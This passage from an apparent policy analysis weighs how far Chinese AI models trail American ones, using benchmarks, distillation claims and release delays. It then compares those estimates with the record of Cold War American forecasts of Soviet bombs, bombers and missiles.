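| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber security only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
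| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on Epoch's index | 5 months |
| Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026, on LiveBench | 3 per cent |

The two Kimi K3 rows describe the same model in the same week. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch's index covers more kinds of task and adjusts for their difficulty. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Moonshot's list of 35 tests left out cyber security, long documents and advanced mathematics. scaling01 computed K3's score on Epoch's index from early results, so the five-month figure is provisional.

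Epoch's four-month figure measures how far open models trail the best closed ones, not how far one country trails another. It leaves out closed Chinese models and would count an open American model as trailing. The average gap in scores was 8 points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace an 8-point rise would take about seven months. The directly measured lag is shorter, probably because the best closed models improved faster than usual in early 2026.

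A percentage gap in test scores is a poor guide to how far one country trails another in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, not from the Chinese government. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) had reported a similar gap of 2.7 per cent in April, from Stanford's AI Index. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points or fewer in mathematics and by 39 points in cyber security. Depending on the test chosen, the gap can be 3 per cent or more than half.

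The same China Daily article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough, down from two to three years before it. Zhang's current figure looks too low, and his earlier one looks too high because Epoch's largest gap since 2023 is 14 months.

People also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* did too, and contrasted it with the fairly steady gap on the Artificial Analysis index. In its text, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months" and did not claim that the gap is widening.

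A rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in points widens. Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a rival seven months behind trailed by 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same seven months is a gap of about 8 points. Changes of method also make gaps hard to compare. In late November Ahmed reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Artificial Analysis had already revised its index, so that 18-point gap is not comparable with earlier ones.

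The gap may be closing faster in cyber security. UK AISI estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee argued in November that it was no longer safe to assume that China was six months behind in this field. It cited an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

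### Borrowed capability

On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities in an "aggressive, malicious and targeted" way (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). The House committee added that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. In a 2026 report, summarised in an online bibliography entry (*'DeepSeek' directory*), Anthropic counted more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 sham accounts, which it linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

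Those counts suggest a large effort, but they do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. Ahmed reports that Chinese laboratories dispute the claim. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and thought distillation might be one reason. Other possible reasons were that following is easier than leading, that developers can train towards a well-known index, and that the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories.

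Accusations that a particular model was distilled from others are hard to check. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only 19 days before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so Z.ai would have had to collect the outputs, train on them and publish the result in that time. That is possible for a late stage of training, but Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be the source of most of GLM-5.2's ability.

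Distillation does not invalidate a test of present capability. A model that can break into a network is equally dangerous regardless of whose outputs it learned from, so a defence ministry concerned about threats in the next month should accept the score without adjusting for distillation.

Distillation matters more when an analyst works backwards from a model's score to a rival's methods. Suppose a Chinese developer uses 100 units of compute and its model performs like one trained with an effective compute of 400. The analyst would infer an algorithmic efficiency of 4. If distillation supplied half of that effective compute, the developer's own methods have an efficiency of only 2. The analyst has overestimated the rival's methods, and would then overestimate its next model if American companies blocked the copying.

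It is uncertain how much they would overestimate it. Ahmed's gap of up to nine months, compared with six or seven now, implies that curbing distillation would set Chinese developers back two or three months. The ChinaTalk estimate of 13 or 14 months excludes every benefit of following American companies closely, including reading their papers and seeing which products succeed. No crackdown could remove all of those benefits.

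Low prices can also be mistaken for efficiency. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, CAISI found that the company's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. By 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. But CAISI calculated cost from the prices developers charge, and the House committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds. Subsidies may therefore explain part of the low price.

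### What companies hold back

A released model is only a lower bound on what its developer has, and release delays can also distort the gap between countries. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The releases are six months apart, but the American company was eight months ahead. In general,

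real gap = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel and released models give the right answer.

The delay between training a model and releasing it is partly documented for American companies. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, almost four months later. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7. The public could first use a model of similar ability on June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, 105 days after staff gained access to Mythos Preview. Both examples understate the delay, because training must have finished before the announcement or the first use by staff.

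Comparing released models also leaves out how long the follower will need to reach the leader's best. The commentator scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. Kimi K3 was about as good as American models roughly five months old, but on their current trend, Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were withholding still better models because of legal uncertainty. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September as American companies released new models. That fits the suspicion, although some of those models may have been finished in the meantime.

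Outsiders know much less about how long Chinese models take to be released after training. Epoch's table gives most of its Chinese models the same date for publication and release, but neither date shows when training ended. If the delay is one month in China and three and a half in the United States, a measured gap of seven months is really nine and a half.

Now suppose Chinese companies started holding their models back for six months and nothing else changed. The real gap would still be nine and a half months, but the gap between releases would grow from seven months to twelve. An analyst who looked only at releases would report that China was falling behind when it had just started to hide more. So a widening gap is good news for Washington only if Chinese companies are releasing as promptly as before.

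Some signs suggest that Chinese developers are becoming more guarded. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max, its roughly trillion-parameter model, only through its own servers, although it has published the parameters of smaller models in the same family. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Neither is clear evidence of a hidden advance. Qwen3-Max scored almost the same on Epoch's index as the best open model in its family, and a company may keep parameters private to earn money.

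Closed models are still harder to test well. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without contacting Z.ai. In July 2026 it had to examine Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the parameters. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. The tests still showed that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in those tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20 of the 41. In a separate simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

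Companies also keep their failures internal. DeepSeek released V4 later than observers expected, and some had speculated that it would produce images as well as text. According to Chinese reporting translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to new chips, and it moved its training software from Nvidia to Huawei hardware. It postponed image generation because it lacked compute and cash. Insiders disclosed this only afterwards. An analyst who assumed from DeepSeek's silence in the second half of 2025 that it was withholding a better model would have been wrong.

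### What Beijing can see of American models

Chinese analysts cannot download and examine most leading American models, which are closed, but American companies and agencies publish a good deal about them. Anthropic, for example, published the date its staff gained access to Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release. CAISI's public report on GLM-5.2 includes results for Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards switched off. It scored 57 per cent on a test of building cyber attacks, against 38 per cent for Opus 4.8.

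Chinese companies can also test the American models on sale, and could do so through the accounts they allegedly used for distillation. They cannot test models that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has finished but not announced. With the delays assumed above, a Chinese official who compared only released models would think China was seven months behind when it was nine or ten. On present evidence, Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to suspect that its rival has better AI than the released models indicate.

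Espionage could correct that error, because a source inside an American laboratory could report the scores of internal models and how long the company keeps them before release. But the public cases concern technology that somebody wanted to use. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) describes the indictment of a former Google engineer for allegedly trying to steal information about the hardware and software behind Google's AI supercomputing. According to the charges, he meant to use it for his own start-up and another company. The report judged that espionage very likely helps China's AI industry, but that crediting it with all of the country's progress would be inaccurate.

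In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If they are right, Washington's estimates of rival AI are also less certain, because outsiders would see the effect of a stolen training method only when the rival released a model that used it. An analyst who doesn't know what has been stolen might assume that China already has everything inside an American laboratory.

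The released models give some reason to doubt that Chinese developers regularly obtain current American methods. If they did, their models should trail American ones by less than the several months that most measurements show. The released models might still trail by that much if the developers lacked the compute to use the stolen methods, or if they were not releasing the results.

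## What surprise releases reveal about earlier estimates

When a rival publishes a model, analysts can check their earlier estimates against it. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that in late 2022 some experts put American technology three years or more ahead of China's. After R1, people spoke of a lead of months, and after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026, they spoke of weeks. Both the estimate of three years or more and the estimate of weeks fall outside the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025.

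The table compares expectations with results for five Chinese releases that attracted wide attention.

| Release | Expectation beforehand | First impression | After closer testing | Earlier estimate of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | Export controls would keep such an advanced chip out of reach | China had beaten the controls | A real advance, still years behind the leaders | Too low |
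| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | OpenAI was four to six months ahead of all competitors | A Chinese company had caught up for $6 million | Some months behind, at a much higher total cost | Right about the time, wrong about who would follow |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Several months or more behind | Two months behind, on DeepSeek's figures | Eight months behind | About right |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About eight months behind | Close to the best American models at coding | Six months behind, four to seven in cyber security | Slightly too low |
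| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Six to 12 months behind | The American lead was gone | Four to six months behind | Slightly too low |

### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to prevent Chinese factories from making processors more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, which is a more advanced generation.

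Anyone who assumed that the controls capped what SMIC could make had underestimated the company, despite public evidence of its progress. TechInsights had reported a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, from a cryptocurrency-mining machine, in July 2022. Raimondo told a House committee in September 2023 that her department had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". Taking one phone apart could not refute her claim, because production at scale depends on how many usable chips SMIC gets from each wafer.

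### DeepSeek R1

OpenAI was nearly right about the timing. Before it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the company told officials that it had a lead of four to six months, and R1 appeared five months later, according to The Washington Times. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to reproduce its advance. An official who remembered OpenAI's estimate would have known roughly when a competitor would catch up, but could easily have assumed that the competitor would be American.

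CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly found that DeepSeek's performance and costs continued existing trends, and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them with a team trained almost entirely in China. Some outsiders had said so in advance, including The Wire China, whose *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* appeared while Joe Biden was still president. Nvidia also knew DeepSeek well, since it gave the company technical support in 2024, according to a congressional letter quoted in a news report on LexisNexis.

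Later corrections mostly concerned how DeepSeek built its models. The $6 million figure comes from its paper on V3, the model on which it based R1. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers and owned 60,000 Nvidia chips. Both figures can be right, because the first is the rent for one training run and the second is the price of the companies' equipment. The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's count could have completed the V3 run in under 12 days, leaving plenty of time for experiments.

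The other correction concerned restricted chips. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Reuters reported growing suspicion in Washington that DeepSeek's capabilities "may have been exaggerated" and relied heavily on American technology.

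The official spoke anonymously and offered no evidence that outsiders could check. CSIS thought DeepSeek had probably told the truth about V3, because many of the model's techniques make up for slow connections between chips, the H800's main weakness. A developer with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to invent those techniques. That leaves open whether DeepSeek also owned H100s and used them for R1, as some Chinese media reported.

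If DeepSeek used more compute than it reported, its methods were less efficient than they seemed. In the formula E = C × A, effective compute (E) is physical compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). Anyone could test R1, so estimates of its effective compute did not depend on DeepSeek's account, and a higher figure for C therefore means a lower one for A. Fist calculated that DeepSeek was ten times as efficient as Anthropic, based on about 2,000 chips. If DeepSeek had used twice the compute, it would have been five times as efficient. People who accepted the low figure would then have underestimated China's compute and overestimated the efficiency of its methods.

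Washington had already misjudged China's compute once. Government sources told CSIS that the officials who wrote the 2022 controls expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a 2017 chip, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a compliant replacement. But Nvidia was able to slow the A100's connections to other chips by blowing tiny fuses built into the finished chip. It sold the result as the A800, then made the H800 with minor redesign. Former officials said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government did not ban the two chips until October 2023. So when R1 appeared, some officials had known for two years that Chinese companies had better hardware than the controls were meant to allow.

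Some commentators overcorrected and called R1 a propaganda operation. Researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, which ruled that out. CSIS adds that American companies had already discovered some of the techniques and kept them private, so part of the apparent Chinese lead in methods came from American secrecy.

Sources agree less about how close R1 came to the best American models. Fist put DeepSeek's best work about eight months behind, while Stanford researchers found that R1 matched the most advanced American model in February 2025, according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. Timing may explain part of the difference. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi argues that DeepSeek released R1 just before several American launches, which showed within two weeks that American companies were still ahead.

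### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

V4 was the least surprising of the five releases. In testimony prepared for a hearing on April 16, 2026, Chan had said that China's best models lagged by "several months or more", and CAISI later put V4 Pro eight months behind. British results were similar. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow cyber tests, a lag of about five to eight months. In a longer simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

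Anyone who expected DeepSeek's V4 to repeat the shock of R1 expected too much. In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. If that gap had stayed the same, V4 would have performed at least slightly better than it did a year later, but Recorded Future did not predict V4's performance.

GLM-5.2 was slightly closer to American models than expected. CAISI put it six months behind, after estimating the usual American lead at about eight. The cyber results differed more from UK AISI's earlier range of six to ten months. GLM-5.2 came closest to a model released 4.3 months earlier on the narrow tests, and to one released just under seven months earlier on the longer attack. A government that had planned on a ten-month lead in cyber security would have had several months less to prepare.

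### Kimi K3

A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the lead was gone. Other analysts said K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks", according to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026).

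Axios relied on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences. K3 ranked first in front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see), with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. On Arena's usual scale, that gap means users prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 scored about 39 per cent, while some American models scored close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

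Within a week, official testers had published results that contradicted the idea that the American lead had vanished. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. These were preliminary tests of one skill, but broader comparisons also put K3 behind. Zvi thought it was at least four months behind and most likely six. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former government adviser, judged its coding to be about as good as that of the best public models from the first quarter of 2026.

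Axios said K3 was 40 per cent cheaper than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found a larger gap, with K3 costing $0.94 per task and Opus 4.8 costing $1.80, but OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol cost only $1.04.

The Korea Times attributes K3's fall from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index between July and September to newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The size of the fall depends on how many companies had released something better, so it is a poor measure of how many months K3 was behind. An official who had used K3's third place to estimate the gap would have had to revise that estimate within two months, although K3 had not changed.

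It is unclear how much of K3's success came from hidden improvements in methods. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, credited a small and very talented team and said Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Zvi argued that much of the gain came from size, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model so far. He also noted that K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. An analyst who had extended that line would have made a good forecast without knowing Moonshot's methods.

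SemiAnalysis's claim still held if read strictly, because K3 did not reach the frontier. But a reader who took it to mean that Chinese models would stay at least eight months behind would have been wrong.

### Why the record shows mostly underestimates

When a company releases something better than analysts expected, their underestimate becomes clear that day. An overestimate becomes clear only when something they expected fails to appear, which rarely makes news because it doesn't happen on a particular date, as Moonshot's July 16 model launch did.

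Suppose analysts estimate ten rival programmes, rating five too high and five too low by the same amount. The five underrated programmes release surprisingly strong models. The five overrated ones release nothing that stands out, or are late, and analysts conclude that they need more time. The public record then shows five errors, all underestimates. A reader would infer that the analysts always underestimate rivals, although their errors were balanced.

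In practice some overestimates do come to light. Let q_u be the chance that an underestimate becomes public and q_o the chance that an overestimate does. The true ratio of underestimates to overestimates is then

true ratio = observed ratio × (q_o / q_u)

If underestimates and overestimates are equally common, but the public has an 80 per cent chance of learning of an underestimate (q_u) and a 10 per cent chance of learning of an overestimate (q_o), it will on average learn of eight underestimates for every overestimate. If q_o were 40 per cent, the same eight-to-one record would mean that underestimates were four times as common as overestimates. Nobody has measured either probability for AI, so counting surprises cannot show whether governments are biased.

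Secrecy can also hide underestimates. If a laboratory keeps its best model internal, outsiders have no release to show them that they underestimated it. China's lithography prototype similarly stayed out of the news for most of 2025. Chinese AI companies have usually released their models quickly, so their successes are easier to see than those of a secret military project.

The timing of releases adds to the impression that China keeps leaping forward. As Zvi points out, Chinese companies seem to fall further behind between releases, as their best model ages, and to catch up when they release a new one. If a rival releases a model every six months, and each is five months behind on the day it appears, the gap looks like 11 months just before each release and five months just after. An official who checks only before releases will be surprised every time, though the rival has kept the same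 distance. This effect was smaller in July 2026 because GLM-5.2 was only a month old. It had made the gap look like six months in June and seven by mid-July, and K3 then cut the apparent gap to about five.

The five releases in the table are also an unrepresentative sample, because people remember the models that caused alarm. Zvi lists ten other potential "DeepSeek moments" between R1 and K3, including DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 and the AI agent Manus. Someone who remembers only R1 and K3 will overestimate how often Chinese releases surprise observers.

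### Overestimates that did not come true

Few overestimates of Chinese AI are documented, and the clearest concern models that anyone could test. In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat OpenAI on one test of complex tasks, according to a commentary in The Straits Times. It quoted a Bloomberg Economics analyst who said investors now accepted that Chinese laboratories "can match frontier capabilities at lower cost". CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It performed worse than the older GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber security and software tasks.

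This mistake, like the verdict that K3 had ended the American lead, was easy to find because testers had the model. Overestimates of unreleased models are much harder to catch. At a Pentagon symposium in February 2024, AI specialists warned that China had caught up and had even pulled ahead in some areas, according to The Washington Times (2024). Epoch's figures do not support the claim that China had caught up in general models, because the narrowest gap they show from 2023 to 2025 was four months. The claim that China had pulled ahead in some areas could be true of almost any narrow skill. The warning seems to have prompted no public inquiry like those that followed R1, although the specialists may have been wrong by as many months as the officials whom R1 surprised.

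After Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, observers speculated that SMIC would soon supply the company with 5-nanometre processors. Some expected a new Huawei laptop to contain one, but when TechInsights took the laptop apart in June 2025, it found a 7-nanometre chip. The finding received far less attention than the phone had, and was possible only because someone bought the laptop and opened it.

American delays are easier to notice than Chinese ones. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late because it was missing its performance targets. Google had a schedule for the model, and journalists cover the company closely. DeepSeek's mid-2025 training failure became public only later.

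Some estimates are so vague that no release could disprove them. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). The releases since then are some evidence against a large hidden lead, because a company with a much better model in 2025 would probably have released something similar by mid-2026. But they don't rule out a programme that China never intended to release.

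Only one overestimate in the public record, the 2021 forecast by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, was the formal judgement of an official body. The others came from journalists, private analysts or individual experts. The intelligence agencies may have made and corrected many more in classified reports, and those reports may also contain underestimates.

Forecasts with dates are easier to check. Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* quotes Rob Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains cyber security specialists. In July 2026 Lee said "we know" that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year. scaling01's trend line pointed to March 2027. The report on Z.ai's newest model that the House Homeland Security Committee cited in November suggests that Lee may have been right about cyber attacks. For his whole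 forecast to be right, an open-weight Chinese model would also have to match Mythos in the other fields that CAISI tests, such as software engineering and mathematics.

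## How past estimates of rival weapons fared

American intelligence agencies have declassified many of their Cold War estimates of Soviet weapons, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built. From the early 1960s, satellite photographs let analysts count Soviet missiles regardless of what they had predicted, which revealed both overestimates and underestimates. AI releases mostly reveal underestimates, because a surprisingly strong model shows that a rival was further ahead than estimated.

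Nobody has produced an overall accuracy score for these estimates. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, once tried to calculate the agency's "batting average" by marking the judgements in its papers right or wrong, but found it impossible. Forecasts of a number or a date are easier to check. Most of those in the table come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by a former CIA analyst.

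| Soviet weapon | American forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 (forecast in 1948) | August 1949 | Underestimate |
| Atomic bombs available in 1950 | 25 | None ready for use | Overestimate |
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800 (1955 to 1957) | Never more than 150 | Overestimate |
| Medium jet bombers | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Underestimate |
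| Intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | Up to 500 (1957) | 4 | Overestimate |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 (1960) | 709 | Underestimate |
| Intercontinental missiles, mid-1970 | 400 to 700 (1964) | 1,371 | Underestimate |

These are striking errors rather than a random sample, so they don't show which kind was more common. In the 1950s, American analysts overestimated the Soviet bombers and missiles that could reach the United States and underestimated those that threatened Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes this to their assumption that Soviet planners shared American priorities. He adds that the evidence about Soviet intelligence estimates is thin, but it suggests they considerably exaggerated the West's capabilities and willingness to start a war.

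### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 American analysts predicted a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. The forecast became less accurate with further work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) reports that by July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and that its analysts repeated this on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. They repeated it again on September 20, after an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion (Burr 2009). The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest possible date but not of the most probable one.

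The analysts had little direct evidence of Soviet progress towards a bomb, so they worked from the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. Britain and the United States had bought up foreign supplies, and from 1946 they and their allies restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. In March 1948 the analysts assumed that these controls were working and concluded that shortages were holding the Soviet programme back.

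Western analysts had evidence that the Soviet uranium programme was larger than they estimated. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole American industry made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts calculated that known Soviet ore could not support a programme of that size, so they discounted the calcium evidence. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

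The analysts based their timetable on the American bomb project. They didn't account for the help the Soviet Union got from spies, from German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb could work. Burr writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Even the analysts' worst case, which assumed in June 1947 that Soviet scientists would progress as fast as the Americans had, gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one more than four months before that.

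Other Americans were further off. Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The historian Vince Houghton blames the failure on organisation, according to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*. Groves had controlled all American intelligence on the German bomb programme, but nobody had similar control over intelligence on the Soviet one.

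After the test, American estimates became too high. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available, but the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and two months later it launched Sputnik. American analysts had previously expected the first operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. In December 1957, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

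Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June a CIA paper accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the agency (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

The test flights suggested a slower programme. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but by August it could count only 15. The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but in February 1960 they still forecast 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. They had little evidence of how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted. One estimate from this period, published in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, therefore calculated how many the Soviet Union would "theoretically" need to cripple American bomber bases, rather than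 how many it was building.

In early 1960 the agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts reasoned from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they found no sign of either. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence. Neither side could prove its case, because American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the most suspicious sites, and the flights over the country stopped.

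The first usable satellite photographs arrived that August. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where missile bases were most likely to be. They could recognise the bases because they closely resembled the launch pads at Soviet test ranges. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also reported that the huge missile programme was a bluff. Tests of a smaller, more practical missile helped explain why the Soviet Union had built so few of the first model, which used fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long.

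In June 1961 the agencies estimated that the existing Soviet force had 50 to 100 launchers, although Army and Navy intelligence thought there were only "a few". In September they announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25, as recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual number in mid-1961 was four. The Air Force still thought there were about 50. It argued, among other things, that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" pointed to a large force, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

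Satellites improved the forecasts as well as the counts. In February 1960 the agencies predicted 350 to 450 launchers by mid-1963. In September 1961 they predicted 75 to 125, and the actual number was 91. A missile base took about 18 months to build, so analysts who could see the construction sites already knew much of what would be completed in the next two years.

### Too low for a decade

Forecasts for later years were too low. Garthoff's figures show that in 1964 even the Air Force, which had led the overestimates a few years earlier, expected the Soviet Union to have only 600 to 900 ICBMs by mid-1970. The Soviet Union had 1,371.

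*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) found that US defence secretaries had usually underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, was answering writers who held that the United States always exaggerated the Soviet threat and was therefore in an arms race with itself. He compared the long-term forecasts in the secretaries' annual statements from 1962 to 1971 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates. Each of the 51 forecasts gave a high and a low figure. The midpoint was above the outcome only twice, and the high figure only nine times. On average, the midpoint was 67 per cent of the outcome for ICBMs, 74 per cent for submarine-launched missiles, 77 per cent for medium bombers and 91 per cent for heavy bombers.

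These averages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the predicted missiles already existed or were under construction. Counting only new additions, Wohlstetter found that the Soviet Union built about three times as many ICBMs as the forecast midpoints implied. Forecasts of launchers already under construction were only 3 per cent too low on average. The large errors came from guessing what Soviet leaders would decide to start next.

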